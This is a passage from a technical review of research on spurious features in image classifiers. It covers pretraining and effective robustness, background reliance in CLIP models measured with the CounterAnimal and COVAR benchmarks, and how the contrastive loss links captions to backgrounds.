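The pretrained classifier did not use the spurious feature at all, but fine-tuning removed this advantage. When the core feature points to the right label and the spurious feature to the wrong one, the fine-tuned classifier and the one trained from zero both give the right label a score of 1.39 − 2.20 = −0.81 and misclassify the picture. At night, if the third feature also points to the right label, the fine-tuned classifier gives that label a score of 1.19 and classifies the picture correctly, while the one trained from zero is still wrong.

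A sensitivity inherited from pretraining can also do harm. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite an experiment with a model pretrained on ImageNet, which has a class for tennis balls, and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, which doesn't. The model remained highly sensitive to tennis balls, unlike a model trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch.

### Tinted and flipped images

Real networks are not linear classifiers, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the rule on four shifts they made by altering ImageNet. A tint replaces each pixel with a mix of 75% original and 25% some colour.

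| Shift | Type | Reference images | Shifted images | Effective robustness of pretrained models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spurious tint | In-support | Half have their class's own tint, half a random one | All have a random tint | Close to zero |
| Label shift | In-support | 500 classes are rare, 500 common | The frequencies are reversed | Close to zero |
| Unseen tint | Out-of-support | No tint | All have a random tint | Substantial |
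| Flip | Out-of-support | Upright | Upside down | Substantial |

The researchers compared two pretrained ViT-B/32 models (base-size vision transformers), CLIP and AugReg, with a baseline of the same architecture that was trained from scratch and measured at different points in its training. They fully fine-tuned each pretrained model, either directly or after a linear probe, and also fine-tuned CLIP starting from its zero-shot classifier. The pattern was the same for both models and all of these fine-tuning methods.

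These experiments are clean, and the spurious tint is a fair test of whether pretraining stops a model from learning a new shortcut. But every network in them is the same size, so they can't show whether a much larger model would rely less on the tint.

### ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet Sketch

Their comparison on natural shifts does include models of different sizes. It covers 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet and 55 that other groups had pretrained and then fine-tuned on it. The largest had a billion parameters and was pretrained on 2 billion image-text pairs. On ImageNet Sketch, which consists of drawings of ImageNet's classes, some of the pretrained models had high effective robustness. On ImageNet-V2, a newer test set that closely resembles the original, none had an effective robustness above 1.80 percentage points.

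The ImageNet-V2 result is weak evidence about spurious features. Cohen-Wang and colleagues themselves suggest that accuracy falls on ImageNet-V2 because more of its images are hard. If so, there may be no misleading cue for a better model to ignore.

They also split each shifted dataset into an in-support part and the rest. To do this, they trained a classifier to distinguish the dataset from ImageNet and used its output to estimate how much likelier each image was under one distribution than the other. Pretrained models had low effective robustness on the in-support part of ImageNet Sketch and much higher effective robustness on the rest. The same was true of ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and cartoons. The difference persisted after they reweighted the images to make the two parts equally difficult. However, only 162 of the 50,889 sketches were in-support, so a single image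 changes accuracy on that part by 0.6 percentage points. On ImageNet-V2, effective robustness was low in both parts.

### Sixty-four images of women

The experiment closest to these benchmarks involves predicting blond hair in CelebA. Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained 100 ResNets from scratch on between 5% and 100% of the data and fitted a line relating their worst-group accuracy to their average accuracy. They then fine-tuned a CLIP ViT-B/32 on all of CelebA, and it was barely above the line. The same model was far above the line when fine-tuned on only 64 images, and it also had high average accuracy.

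Half of the 64 images were CelebA photographs of women. The other half were copies in which an image-editing model had changed the hair from blond to brown or black, or the reverse. The editor also tended to alter skin tone and eye colour, so the copies include only its changes to the hair. The two classes therefore matched in age, hairstyle and everything else except hair colour. Theorem 4.1 suggests why the set did not need photographs of men. If gender never varies in the fine-tuning data, it plays roughly the role of the third feature in the example above, and the model relies on gender as much as it did after pretraining.

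Networks trained from scratch on the edited images were also well above the line, but they needed many more images to reach a comparable accuracy. So pretraining did enable networks to learn hair colour from a few dozen women and apply it to men. A simpler set of 64 women, half of them blond, also worked, though less well than the edited pairs. The figure of 64 slightly understates the data the method needed, because tuning the training settings used 32 different sets drawn from a pool of 16,000 images.

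They tested only one size of CLIP here, but LaBonte and colleagues' ConvNeXt-V2 results on the same task support the same conclusion. In those results, the benefit of a larger model depended on class balancing, which changes the fine-tuning data.

If pretraining and corrections for bias address separate failures, combining them should help more than either alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on satellite images. They trained on images from 2002 to 2012, tested on images from 2016 and 2017, and measured accuracy on the worst region. CLIP pretraining and last-layer retraining (DFR) each gave some effective robustness, and together they gave more. The two methods mostly corrected different images. In a second experiment on tinted and padded CIFAR-10 images, the corrections overlapped more. The combination had the highest accuracy on the shifted test data there, but not the highest effective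 robustness.

### When pretraining changes the features

Theorem 4.1 compares two starting points for a linear classifier on the same input features, but pretraining a network changes the features themselves. For a linear probe on a frozen encoder, the theorem implies that the probe's starting weights don't affect its predictions on in-support images. It doesn't cover what happens when a better encoder replaces a worse one.

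In the three-feature example, suppose a better encoder extracts the core feature correctly in 95 of the 100 pictures instead of 80. The best weight on that feature rises from 1.39 to $\log(95/5) = 2.94$. A picture with a misleading spurious feature now has a score of about 0.75, so the classifier gets it right, even though the spurious feature matches the label as often as before. Larger DINOv2 models could improve on Waterbirds in this way without contradicting the theorem. Pretraining can also rescale features, which makes some easier than others for gradient descent to use.

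Full fine-tuning complicates matters further, because the features keep changing. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, analysed a diagonal linear network, in which the weight $\beta_d$ on each feature is built from products of trainable numbers in two layers. After pretraining they reset the network's output to zero but kept what the first layer had learned. Resetting an ordinary linear classifier to zero would erase everything it gained from pretraining. In the two-layer network, pretraining still affects which of the many solutions that fit the fine-tuning data gradient descent will find. In one limiting case it finds the solution that minimises

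$$\sum_d \frac{\beta_d^2}{|\beta_{\text{PT},d}|}$$

where $\beta_{\text{PT},d}$ is the pretrained weight on feature $d$. Features that mattered in pretraining are cheap to use again, and features that didn't are expensive. This depends on the initial size of the weights in each layer, and in two other limiting cases pretraining has no effect on the solution.

Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, worked out how much data pretraining can save. Suppose a task depends on $s$ of $d$ features, and pretraining has found all but $m$ of them, with the right signs and no irrelevant ones. Without noise, fine-tuning then needs on the order of $s + m\log d$ examples to recover the correct weights. For a task that uses 20 of 10,000 features, that is about 204 examples if pretraining found none of them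 and 66 if it found 15, up to a constant factor. With noisy data and early stopping, irrelevant features learned in pretraining can survive fine-tuning.

Both papers show that Theorem 4.1 doesn't extend to networks that learn features. But they assume that the input features are independent of each other, which rules out a background correlated with the bird, so they don't show that pretraining overcomes a bias in the fine-tuning data.

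### When the data are separable

The theorem also requires the loss to have a minimum. It has no minimum if some set of weights classifies every training example correctly, because scaling those weights up always lowers the loss. This is usually the case for the networks in this dispute, most of which fit nearly all of their training images.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the weights of a linear classifier then grow forever. After $t$ steps they are

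$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + \rho(t)$$

Here $\hat w$ is the max-margin separator, the smallest weights that give the correct label of every training example a score of at least 1. The remainder $\rho(t)$ grows much more slowly than the first term, if at all, so the direction of the weights approaches that of $\hat w$ from any starting point.

In the limit, pretraining has even less influence than Theorem 4.1 allows. The orthogonal part of the initial weights stays the same size while the rest of the weight vector keeps growing. The limit also doesn't depend on how common each kind of example is, since adding copies of an example leaves $\hat w$ unchanged. But $\log t$ is only about 9 after 10,000 steps and 14 after a million, so when training stops in practice, the initial weights can still affect predictions, including on in-support images.

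Cohen-Wang and colleagues saw a related effect with the spurious tint. CLIP kept substantial effective robustness when they fine-tuned it from its zero-shot classifier with a low learning rate or for few epochs. They set these results aside because accuracy was generally lower on both the reference and the shifted images. That is reasonable if the goal is the most accurate classifier, but it means their rule describes models tuned for reference accuracy.

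### Learning from a few counterexamples

Earlier experiments on language models had already shown that pretraining can help against a spurious correlation in the fine-tuning data. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained on ten times as much text. One task was MultiNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. When two sentences share most of their words, the second usually does follow from the first, so word overlap is a spurious feature. A test set called HANS includes pairs where the words overlap but the second sentence doesn't follow. For example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" doesn't imply "The manager saw the tourists." The other task was to spot paraphrases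 among questions from the website Quora. Its difficult test set, PAWS, has pairs with nearly the same words in a different order.

| Model | MultiNLI | HANS | Quora | PAWS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT base, not pretrained | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT base | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT large | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa base | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
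| RoBERTa large | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

Pretraining, larger models and more pretraining text all improved results on HANS but made little difference on PAWS. Tu and colleagues traced this difference to counterexamples in the training data. MultiNLI has 393,000 training pairs, and in 727 of them every word of the second sentence appears in the first but the second doesn't follow from it. Removing the pairs that most strongly contradicted the correlation between word overlap and entailment dropped most pretrained models to near chance on HANS, while removing the same number of random pairs did not. The Quora data contain only 247 counterexamples of the PAWS kind, and these are harder to learn from. Models trained directly on HANS soon reached 100%, while models trained on nearly 12,000 PAWS pairs had difficulty reaching 90%.

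Extra training data from related tasks raised BERT base from 36.1% to 45.9% on PAWS, but most of that gain disappeared when Tu and colleagues removed 228 counterexamples from the Quora data. They concluded that pretraining makes a model better at learning from the few counterexamples in its training data, but doesn't enable it to extrapolate to patterns missing from that data.

That is still a benefit on what looks like an in-support shift. Cohen-Wang and colleagues answer in an appendix that when counterexamples are this rare, the shift is close to out-of-support, so pretraining can help to a limited extent by extrapolating from those few counterexamples. They had found the same effect in their own ImageNet data, where the pretrained models' effective robustness was close to zero when 50% of the pictures had their class's tint, but not when 90% did. They maintain that the underlying bias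 remains.

This answer makes the rule much less definite. A tenth of ImageNet is about 130,000 pictures, or 130 for each class. If a shift with that many counterexamples is still close to out-of-support, then Waterbirds, with 56 waterbirds on land, must be closer still, and the rule no longer predicts that pretraining will fail there. The answer also doesn't explain the result on CelebA. Blond men make up less than 1% of its training images, so this shift should count as close to out-of-support too, yet CLIP showed little effective robustness after fine-tuning on it. The rarity of counterexamples can't be all that matters. How clearly the pretrained model represents the core feature may matter as much.

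## Background cues in CLIP: the CounterAnimal test and its critics

CLIP can depend on backgrounds even without fine-tuning. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (Ranasinghe, McKinzie et al., 2022) tested OpenAI's CLIP zero-shot on Waterbirds. CLIP correctly classified 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land. Landbirds showed the opposite pattern, with 99.1% correct on land and 90.5% on water, so land scenes don't make birds harder to recognise in general. Since the birds are pasted in, they should look much the same on both backgrounds. CLIP must have learned the association between bird type and background during pretraining.

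The same researchers trained an ordinary CLIP and a second model, CLIPpy, on 12 million image-caption pairs. CLIPpy starts from pretrained image and text encoders and represents an image by each feature's highest value across all positions.

| Model | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on land | Landbird on water |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's CLIP, 400M pairs | 88.3% | 70.1% | 99.1% | 90.5% |
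| Ordinary CLIP, 12M pairs | 80.2% | 48.1% | 71.7% | 38.8% |
| CLIPpy, 12M pairs | 76.9% | 74.9% | 84.1% | 80.0% |

The ordinary CLIP dropped more than 30 points when the background changed, while CLIPpy dropped only 2 to 4, so training on web captions doesn't have to produce this much reliance on backgrounds. The exact sizes of these drops are less certain, because Ranasinghe and colleagues classified each image using only the positions that the model did not match to "background", a procedure they designed with CLIPpy in mind. Their results also varied a lot with the wording of the prompts.

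A more direct test is to remove the background. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, used a segmentation model to outline every object in an image. They painted everything outside one object grey, cropped the image around that object and gave the result to CLIP. On Waterbirds, this raised the zero-shot worst-group accuracy (WGA) of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 from 83.6% to 96.0%, cutting the worst-group error by about three quarters. On UrbanCars, it raised WGA from 87.2% to 100%. They kept whichever object made CLIP most confident in the correct label, which could inflate the results. But on Waterbirds, hand-made outlines of the birds gave 96.7%, slightly more than the automatic method.

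### Building CounterAnimal

Waterbirds images are composites with only two kinds of background. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced CounterAnimal, a dataset of natural photographs meant to expose correlations that CLIP models learn from the web, since most existing tests target the weaknesses of models trained on ImageNet.

CounterAnimal's photographs come from iNaturalist, a site where people share photographs of wildlife. The initial collection held the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each animal, and every animal was also an ImageNet class. Photographs were removed if they had wrong labels, damaged pixels or more than one kind of animal, or if the animal was mostly hidden or took up little of the frame. The backgrounds of the rest were then labelled by hand, using 14 types such as snow, grass, water, sky and human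 (a hand holding a beetle, for instance).

Next, Wang and colleagues tested the photographs on one CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on the 400 million image-text pairs of LAION-400M. The model had to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet class names, each placed in the sentence "A photo of ...". They kept a class if accuracy varied by more than 5 percentage points between backgrounds. Photographs with the highest-accuracy background became the class's easy group, and those with the lowest-accuracy background became its hard group. The dataset has 45 classes, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones.

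The model correctly classified 97.62% of ice bears (polar bears) photographed on snow and 70.91% of those on grass. For vultures, accuracy fell from 87.76% against the sky to 41.84% in trees. Average accuracy over the 45 classes was 67.13% on the easy photographs and 36.95% on the hard ones, a drop of 30.18 points.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the background labels are rough, because a photograph can show both grass and a tree. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that edit image representations, merged similar labels such as grass, green and forest before using the dataset. Zaazou and Thomas used the dataset for two-class tasks, such as telling a ptarmigan from a prairie chicken. In their training set, each species appears on only one background, while the test set also shows each species on the other's background.

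### Results by model size and pretraining data

Wang and colleagues found a drop in every CLIP model they tested that could recognise the animals at all. The table gives some of their results. B, L, H, G and bigG are vision transformer sizes, from smallest to largest, and the number after the slash is the width of each image patch in pixels. DataComp and DFN are filtered datasets.

| CLIP model | Pretraining data | Easy | Hard | Drop in points |
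| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.11% | 52.17% | 20.94 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.18% | 53.18% | 20.00 |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI, 400M | 73.08% | 56.56% | 16.52 |
| ViT-B/16 | DataComp-1B | 80.36% | 64.24% | 16.12 |
| ViT-B/16 | DFN-2B | 85.03% | 70.61% | 14.42 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 80.90% | 63.31% | 17.59 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.23% | 66.27% | 15.96 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.29% | 79.90% | 9.39 |
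| ViT-L/14 | DFN-2B | 90.77% | 80.55% | 10.22 |
| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 85.74% | 73.13% | 12.61 |
| ViT-G/14 | LAION-2B | 86.81% | 73.32% | 13.49 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.57% | 76.96% | 10.61 |

Among the models trained on LAION-2B, the drop falls from 20.00 points for ViT-B/16 to 10.61 for ViT-bigG/14, though it rises slightly at ViT-G/14. Training on LAION-2B instead of LAION-400M, which has a fifth as many pairs, reduces the drop by only 0.94 points for ViT-B/16 and 1.63 for ViT-L/14. The drop is much smaller for models trained on the filtered collections. For ViT-L/14, it is 9.39 points with DataComp-1B, which is about half the size of LAION-2B, compared with 15.96 with LAION-2B.

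But the drop is a poor measure of reliance when models differ in overall accuracy. A ViT-B/32 trained on a 14-million-pair subset of DataComp lost only 14.26 points, less than most of the models in the table, because its accuracy on the easy photographs was just 25.91% to begin with.

We can use the $\Phi^{-1}$ scale from effective robustness to estimate how much of the benefit of size comes from higher accuracy alone. On that scale, the gap between easy and hard accuracy is about 0.54 for the LAION-2B ViT-B/16. If ViT-bigG/14 had the same gap, its 87.57% accuracy on easy photographs would correspond to about 73.1% on hard ones, a drop of 14.5 points. Higher accuracy alone would therefore explain more than half of the drop's decrease from 20.00 to 10.61 points. The remaining 4 points or so suggest less reliance on the background. This estimate is rough because it assumes a slope of 1. Wang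 and colleagues made their own comparison of effective robustness and found that the benefits of larger models and better data held up.

### CLIP models and ImageNet models

Wang and colleagues also tested 15 models trained on ImageNet with ordinary labels, which generally had smaller drops than CLIP models. We can control for overall accuracy by comparing models that do equally well on the easy photographs. The choice of prompt also matters in this comparison. The main results use one sentence per class, while OpenAI's usual method averages the text embeddings of 80 sentences.

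| Model | Easy | Hard | Drop in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet ViT-B/16 | 84.97% | 74.98% | 9.99 |
| DFN-2B CLIP ViT-B/16, one prompt | 85.03% | 70.61% | 14.42 |
| DFN-2B CLIP ViT-B/16, 80 prompts | 85.20% | 74.33% | 10.87 |
| ImageNet ConvNeXt-L | 89.12% | 81.47% | 7.65 |
| DataComp-1B CLIP ViT-L/14, one prompt | 89.29% | 79.90% | 9.39 |
| DataComp-1B CLIP ViT-L/14, 80 prompts | 89.56% | 81.21% | 8.35 |

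With one prompt, the two CLIP models are 4.4 and 1.6 points behind the ImageNet models on the hard photographs, but with 80 prompts both are within a point of them. Wang and colleagues still conclude that ImageNet models are generally more robust on this dataset, and the tables support this for CLIP models trained on unfiltered data. But the best CLIP model they tested, a ViT-H/14 trained on DFN-5B with larger input images, lost 6.56 points even with one prompt, less than any of the 15 ImageNet models lost.

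The comparison is also uneven because an ImageNet classifier has been trained on many labelled examples of exactly these classes, while a zero-shot CLIP model has to recognise an animal from its name. A CLIP model that has learned little about what a water ouzel looks like is more likely to rely on the stream behind it.

### Classes selected on one model's errors

A CLIP model's failures determined which classes entered CounterAnimal and which backgrounds counted as hard, so the selection itself produces part of the gap for CLIP models. Comparing the backgrounds with the highest and lowest accuracy will show some difference even if backgrounds have no effect. An average class has about 159 easy and 132 hard photographs. At 70% accuracy, the difference between two groups of that size has a standard error of about 5 points, the same as the threshold for keeping a class. The smallest gap for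 any class was 10 points.

Other CLIP models have smaller drops than the model used for the selection. Among models with the same ViT-B/32 architecture, the drop was 24.20 points with LAION-2B training data and 23.51 with OpenAI's, compared with 30.18 for the selection model. In a few classes the drop disappears. For example, beavers are supposed to be easier to recognize in water than on grass, but the ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-400M did 9.27 points better on grass. Wang and colleagues accept that such classes may be overfitted to the selection model. They also found that the selection model's drop shrank to 23.46 points with the 80 prompts, and they suspect that the selection overfitted the prompt more than the model. To limit the problem, they left ViT-B/32 and LAION-400M out of their conclusions about scale.

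Their main defence is a second dataset, CounterAnimal-I, for which they repeated the selection, apparently with an ImageNet model. The drop of the ImageNet ViT-B/16 rose from 9.99 to 18.42 points, making it larger than that of the DFN-2B CLIP ViT-B/16, which barely changed, from 14.42 to 14.64. They take this as evidence that the procedure reliably finds the spurious features of whichever kind of model is used for the selection.

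That is a reasonable defence of the procedure, but it weakens the claim that ImageNet models are more robust. The ImageNet model loses an average of 14.2 points across the two datasets, and the CLIP model loses 14.5. The result for CLIP models is more reliable, because most of them lose about as much on photographs selected with an ImageNet model as on photographs selected with a CLIP model.

Wang and colleagues also looked for the correlations in web data. They used Have I Been Trained, a search tool for training images, to count how often each animal appeared on its easy and hard backgrounds. The easy background was more common for 36 of the 44 animals in their list. Ice bears, for example, appeared 17 times on snow and once on grass. This fits their explanation, which they also support with a theorem about CLIP's training objective. But the counts are small, and some animals don't fit.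 Arctic foxes appeared slightly more often on grass, their hard background, than on snow.

Another problem is that some animals change appearance along with the background. Arctic foxes and ptarmigans, two of the 45 classes, are usually white in winter and brown in summer, so a fox on grass looks different from a fox on snow. The arctic fox has the largest drop in accuracy of any class for the ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-2B, from 78.05% to 21.85%, and some of that drop is probably due to the fox's coat rather than the background. Testing more models can't separate the two effects, because a photograph that is hard for some reason other than its background is likely to be hard for all of them.

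### Animals without their backgrounds

If the backgrounds cause the whole gap in accuracy between easy and hard photographs, masking them should remove it. Rubinstein and colleagues tried this on CounterAnimal with OpenAI's ViT-L/14, and the gap fell from 15.0 to 8.5 points. They used the true label to choose which object to keep. When they chose it by the confidence of a group of five CLIP models instead, the gap was 8.8 points, so using the label made little difference here.

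They also tried AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that takes the object's outline as an extra input alongside the whole picture. Its gap fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. This is weaker evidence that backgrounds don't matter, because the background can still influence the model. On Waterbirds, too, AlphaCLIP gained less from the outlines than ordinary CLIP gained from grey backgrounds.

Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the hard photographs may be 8 to 10 points harder regardless of background. For OpenAI's ViT-L/14, that leaves at most 6.5 of the 15 points for the background to explain. Even this may be too much, because cropping also enlarges the animal, which could help more on the hard photographs if their animals are smaller. On the other hand, CLIP may handle some cut-outs on plain grey badly because such images are unusual.

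For the ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp, the gap was about 10 points with or without the background, and for a ViT-H/14 trained on DFN-5B it was about 6 points either way. Removing the background brings the gap for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 to roughly that of the DataComp model of the same size. This suggests that most of the difference between those two models on CounterAnimal comes from how much they use backgrounds, which would support Wang and colleagues' view that filtered data helps.

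### Look-alike species

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, examined individual errors to find out what caused them. Their method, Cluster-based Concept Importance (CCI), divides an image into regions and measures how much each contributes to CLIP's answer. It first groups the image's patches into seven clusters with similar embeddings, so that one cluster might cover a bird and another the water. It then stops the model from attending to one cluster at a time and records how far the similarity between image and text falls. If $s$ is the original similarity and $s_k$ the similarity without cluster $k$, the weight of that cluster is

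$$w_k = \frac{s - s_k}{\sum_j (s - s_j)}$$

The weights form a heatmap. For each wrong answer, Agarwal and colleagues computed the heatmap for the class that CLIP chose and compared it with outlines of the foreground and background from a segmentation model. They classified an error as background-driven if the heatmap overlapped more with the background than with the foreground. For the remaining errors, they asked GPT-4o whether the chosen class and the true class look alike.

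CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Only 6.23% of the errors on easy photographs and 7.26% of those on hard photographs were background-driven. About 60% of the errors on CounterAnimal were confusions between similar-looking classes, such as mistaking a jaguar for a cheetah. Agarwal and colleagues also point out that the easy and hard groups differ in pose. For example, flamingos appear against water in the easy group and against sky in the hard group, and a flying flamingo has a very different shape from a wading one.

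The two percentages are similar, but the hard photographs have more errors overall, so background-driven errors occur on about 2.0% of easy photographs and 3.4% of hard ones. This difference accounts for 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap, or about a tenth. When measured by masking, the background's share is as high as 43% for a larger CLIP model, so either the models differ a great deal or the methods measure different things.

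### COVAR

Agarwal and colleagues built a replacement, COVAR, from 50 ImageNet photographs in each of 33 classes, including animals, vehicles and furniture. They used an image-editing model, Emu2, to put each object on 20 backgrounds, such as a railway track, a desert, a living room and a cloud, producing 33,000 images. Because the same object appears on every background, differences in species, pose or season can't explain differences in accuracy between backgrounds.

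On average, CLIP ViT-B/16 was 23.78 points less accurate on these images than on the original photographs. Accuracy hardly changed for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes but fell by more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels. The researchers then made 11 more versions of every image, changing its scale, viewpoint, orientation, position or crop, for a total of 396,000 images.

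They tested 18 variants of CLIP and its relative SigLIP. The table gives results for 12 of them on the images with new backgrounds and on versions with a smaller object and more background.

| Model | Pretraining data | Accuracy, new background | Background-driven share of errors | Accuracy, smaller object | Background-driven share of errors, smaller object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
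| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 47.9% | 14.0% | 22.1% | 38.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 52.2% | 15.6% | 25.0% | 33.9% |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 56.5% | 17.1% | 28.3% | 30.1% |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 59.7% | 16.9% | 30.1% | 35.5% |
| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 60.2% | 16.4% | 31.0% | 33.8% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 61.6% | 17.8% | 33.5% | 32.7% |
| ViT-B/32 | DataComp-1B | 55.8% | 23.6% | 24.2% | 50.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | DataComp-1B | 55.7% | 14.2% | 27.2% | 30.5% |
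| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 62.2% | 15.7% | 32.6% | 30.2% |
| ViT-L/14 | DFN-2B | 59.1% | 15.7% | 31.1% | 29.6% |
| ViT-H/14 | DFN-5B | 63.2% | 16.2% | 38.2% | 29.4% |
| SigLIP 2 SO/14 | WebLI | 63.3% | 25.3% | 36.9% | 42.3% |

Larger models are more accurate, but the background-driven share of their errors doesn't fall. Among the models trained on LAION-2B, ViT-L/14 and ViT-bigG/14 both make background-driven errors on about 6.8% of images with new backgrounds. The training data makes a modest difference. For ViT-L/14, the rate is 7.4% with OpenAI's data, 6.8% with LAION-2B, 6.4% with DFN-2B and 5.9% with DataComp.

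Agarwal and colleagues conclude that curated data reduce reliance on the background, but that model size alone doesn't. The DataComp ViT-B/32 is an exception, with a higher share of background-driven errors than any OpenAI or LAION-2B model in the table. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to its coarse patches, since the ViT-B/16 trained on the same data does much better. But when only the background changes, OpenAI's ViT-B/32 has a slightly lower share of these errors than OpenAI's ViT-B/16, so patch size can't be the whole explanation.

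CounterAnimal could also underestimate reliance on backgrounds, because Wang and colleagues removed the photographs in which the animal was small. When the object shrinks, accuracy falls sharply and the background-driven share roughly doubles for most models.

### Edited images and heatmaps as evidence

COVAR's two main measurements are hard to reconcile. If the editing changed only the background, the new background caused the entire 23.78-point fall in ViT-B/16's accuracy. But the model misclassifies 47.8% of the edited images, and judged by the heatmaps, only 15.6% of those errors, or about 7.5% of the images, are background-driven. Even if the model had correctly classified the images behind these errors before the editing, they would explain less than a third of the fall. Either the editing made the objects harder to recognise or the heatmaps fail to show most of the background's influence.

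Heatmaps probably miss some of the background's effect because they show which parts of an image support the model's answer. They can reveal a misleading background, but not the absence of a helpful one. Agarwal and colleagues show a photograph of a water ouzel that CLIP classifies correctly because of the water around it. When the bird is on a railway track, CLIP lacks that cue and may mistake it for a similar species. The heatmap will then probably fall on the bird, and the error will be counted as a confusion between look-alikes. The same could happen with a black swan on bare ground in CounterAnimal, so the figures of 6 to 7% are best read as a lower bound.

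Some details of the method could lower the figures further. The segmentation model is prompted for the named animal and for "foreground objects", so a hand holding a dung beetle may count as foreground even though CounterAnimal treats it as background. The main text of *Concept Regions Matter* describes CCI as blocking attention at every layer, but the supplement describes blocking it only in the final block. If the supplement is right, the patches that show the bird already contain information from the rest of the image when attention is blocked, and CCI would attribute that information to the bird.

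Different heatmap methods also disagree. On misclassified Waterbirds images, CCI places 16.4% of the attention on the background, while a rival method, TextSpan, places 4.2%. Agarwal and colleagues count the higher figure in CCI's favour, which is plausible given how much masking helps on Waterbirds. But the gap also shows that estimates of background reliance can depend heavily on the method. The number of clusters seems to matter less, since CCI's scores on standard tests of heatmap quality were stable between 3 and 10 clusters.

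The evidence that the edits left the objects intact is a study in which 41 participants rated how well the edited images preserved the main object, giving an average of 4.86 out of 5. But people may miss small changes to scales or feathers, and such details can distinguish similar species. CLIP may also be less accurate on generated images whatever the background. Placing each object on a newly generated version of its usual background would help separate these effects from the effect of an unfamiliar scene. Some of COVAR's scenes are also absurd, such as a dishwasher in the ocean, whereas Wang and colleagues' hard photographs all show animals in real settings.

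Damage to the objects can't explain every result. Agarwal and colleagues listed the classes that CLIP predicted most often for each background. On railway tracks these were locomotives, bullet trains and freight cars, even for objects unrelated to trains. CLIP recognised an African elephant on a railway track, but predicted "freight car" when the researchers made the elephant smaller. Poor editing could cause many kinds of errors, but there is no reason for the wrong answers to be trains unless the model is using the track.

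## How word pairings in captions become visual cues

CLIP models associate railway tracks with trains and snow with polar bears, although no one trained them to classify trains or polar bears. The associations must come from captioned web images, and CLIP's training loss helps explain how they form.

### The contrastive loss

CLIP learns from batches of $N$ images and their $N$ captions. Let $s_{ij}$ be the similarity between the embeddings of image $i$ and caption $j$, and let $\tau$ be a temperature that sets how strongly the model favours the best match. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, write the loss in a form equivalent to

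$$\ell = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\ln\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}\; -\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}\ln\frac{e^{s_{jj}/\tau}}{\sum_{i} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

The first sum treats each image as a multiple-choice question with the $N$ captions as answers. The fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right caption, and the loss is low when that probability is close to 1. In the second sum, each caption is the question and the images are the answers. Gradient descent makes each matching pair more similar and pushes apart the mismatched pairs to which the model assigns the highest probabilities.

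This procedure does not depend on which part of the image the caption names. Suppose a batch of 1,000 pairs includes a photograph of a polar bear on snow with the caption "a polar bear in the Arctic". Nine other captions also fit a snowy picture, because they mention things like skiers or huskies. One other caption mentions a polar bear, but in a zoo pool. If the model divides its probability equally among the captions it can't rule out, the image adds the following amounts to the first sum.

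| What the model uses | Captions it can't rule out | Loss for this image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1,000 | 6.91 |
| Snow only | 10 | 2.30 |
| Bear only | 2 | 0.69 |
| Bear and snow | 1 | 0 |

Snow alone removes two thirds of the loss, even though the caption doesn't mention it. Using the snow lowers the loss even for a model that recognises every polar bear, whereas an ordinary classifier that recognised every polar bear couldn't improve further by using the background.

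Snow in an image is a reasonable clue that its caption is about the Arctic. In zero-shot classification, snow becomes a spurious feature because the embedding of "a photo of a polar bear" still lies close to snowy images, even though the Arctic is not in the text.

### Theorem 1 and the strength of the background

Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, worked out what a simplified CLIP learns. They made both encoders linear and replaced the logarithms in the loss with plain differences between similarities. After training, the similarity between an image with features $u$ and a text with features $v$ is approximately proportional to

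$$\sum_i\sum_j C_{ij}\,u_i\,v_j$$

where $C_{ij}$ measures how strongly feature $i$ of the images and feature $j$ of the captions vary together across the training pairs. If cows usually stand on grass, grass in the images varies with "cow" in the captions, so grass in a new image makes it more similar to the word "cow".

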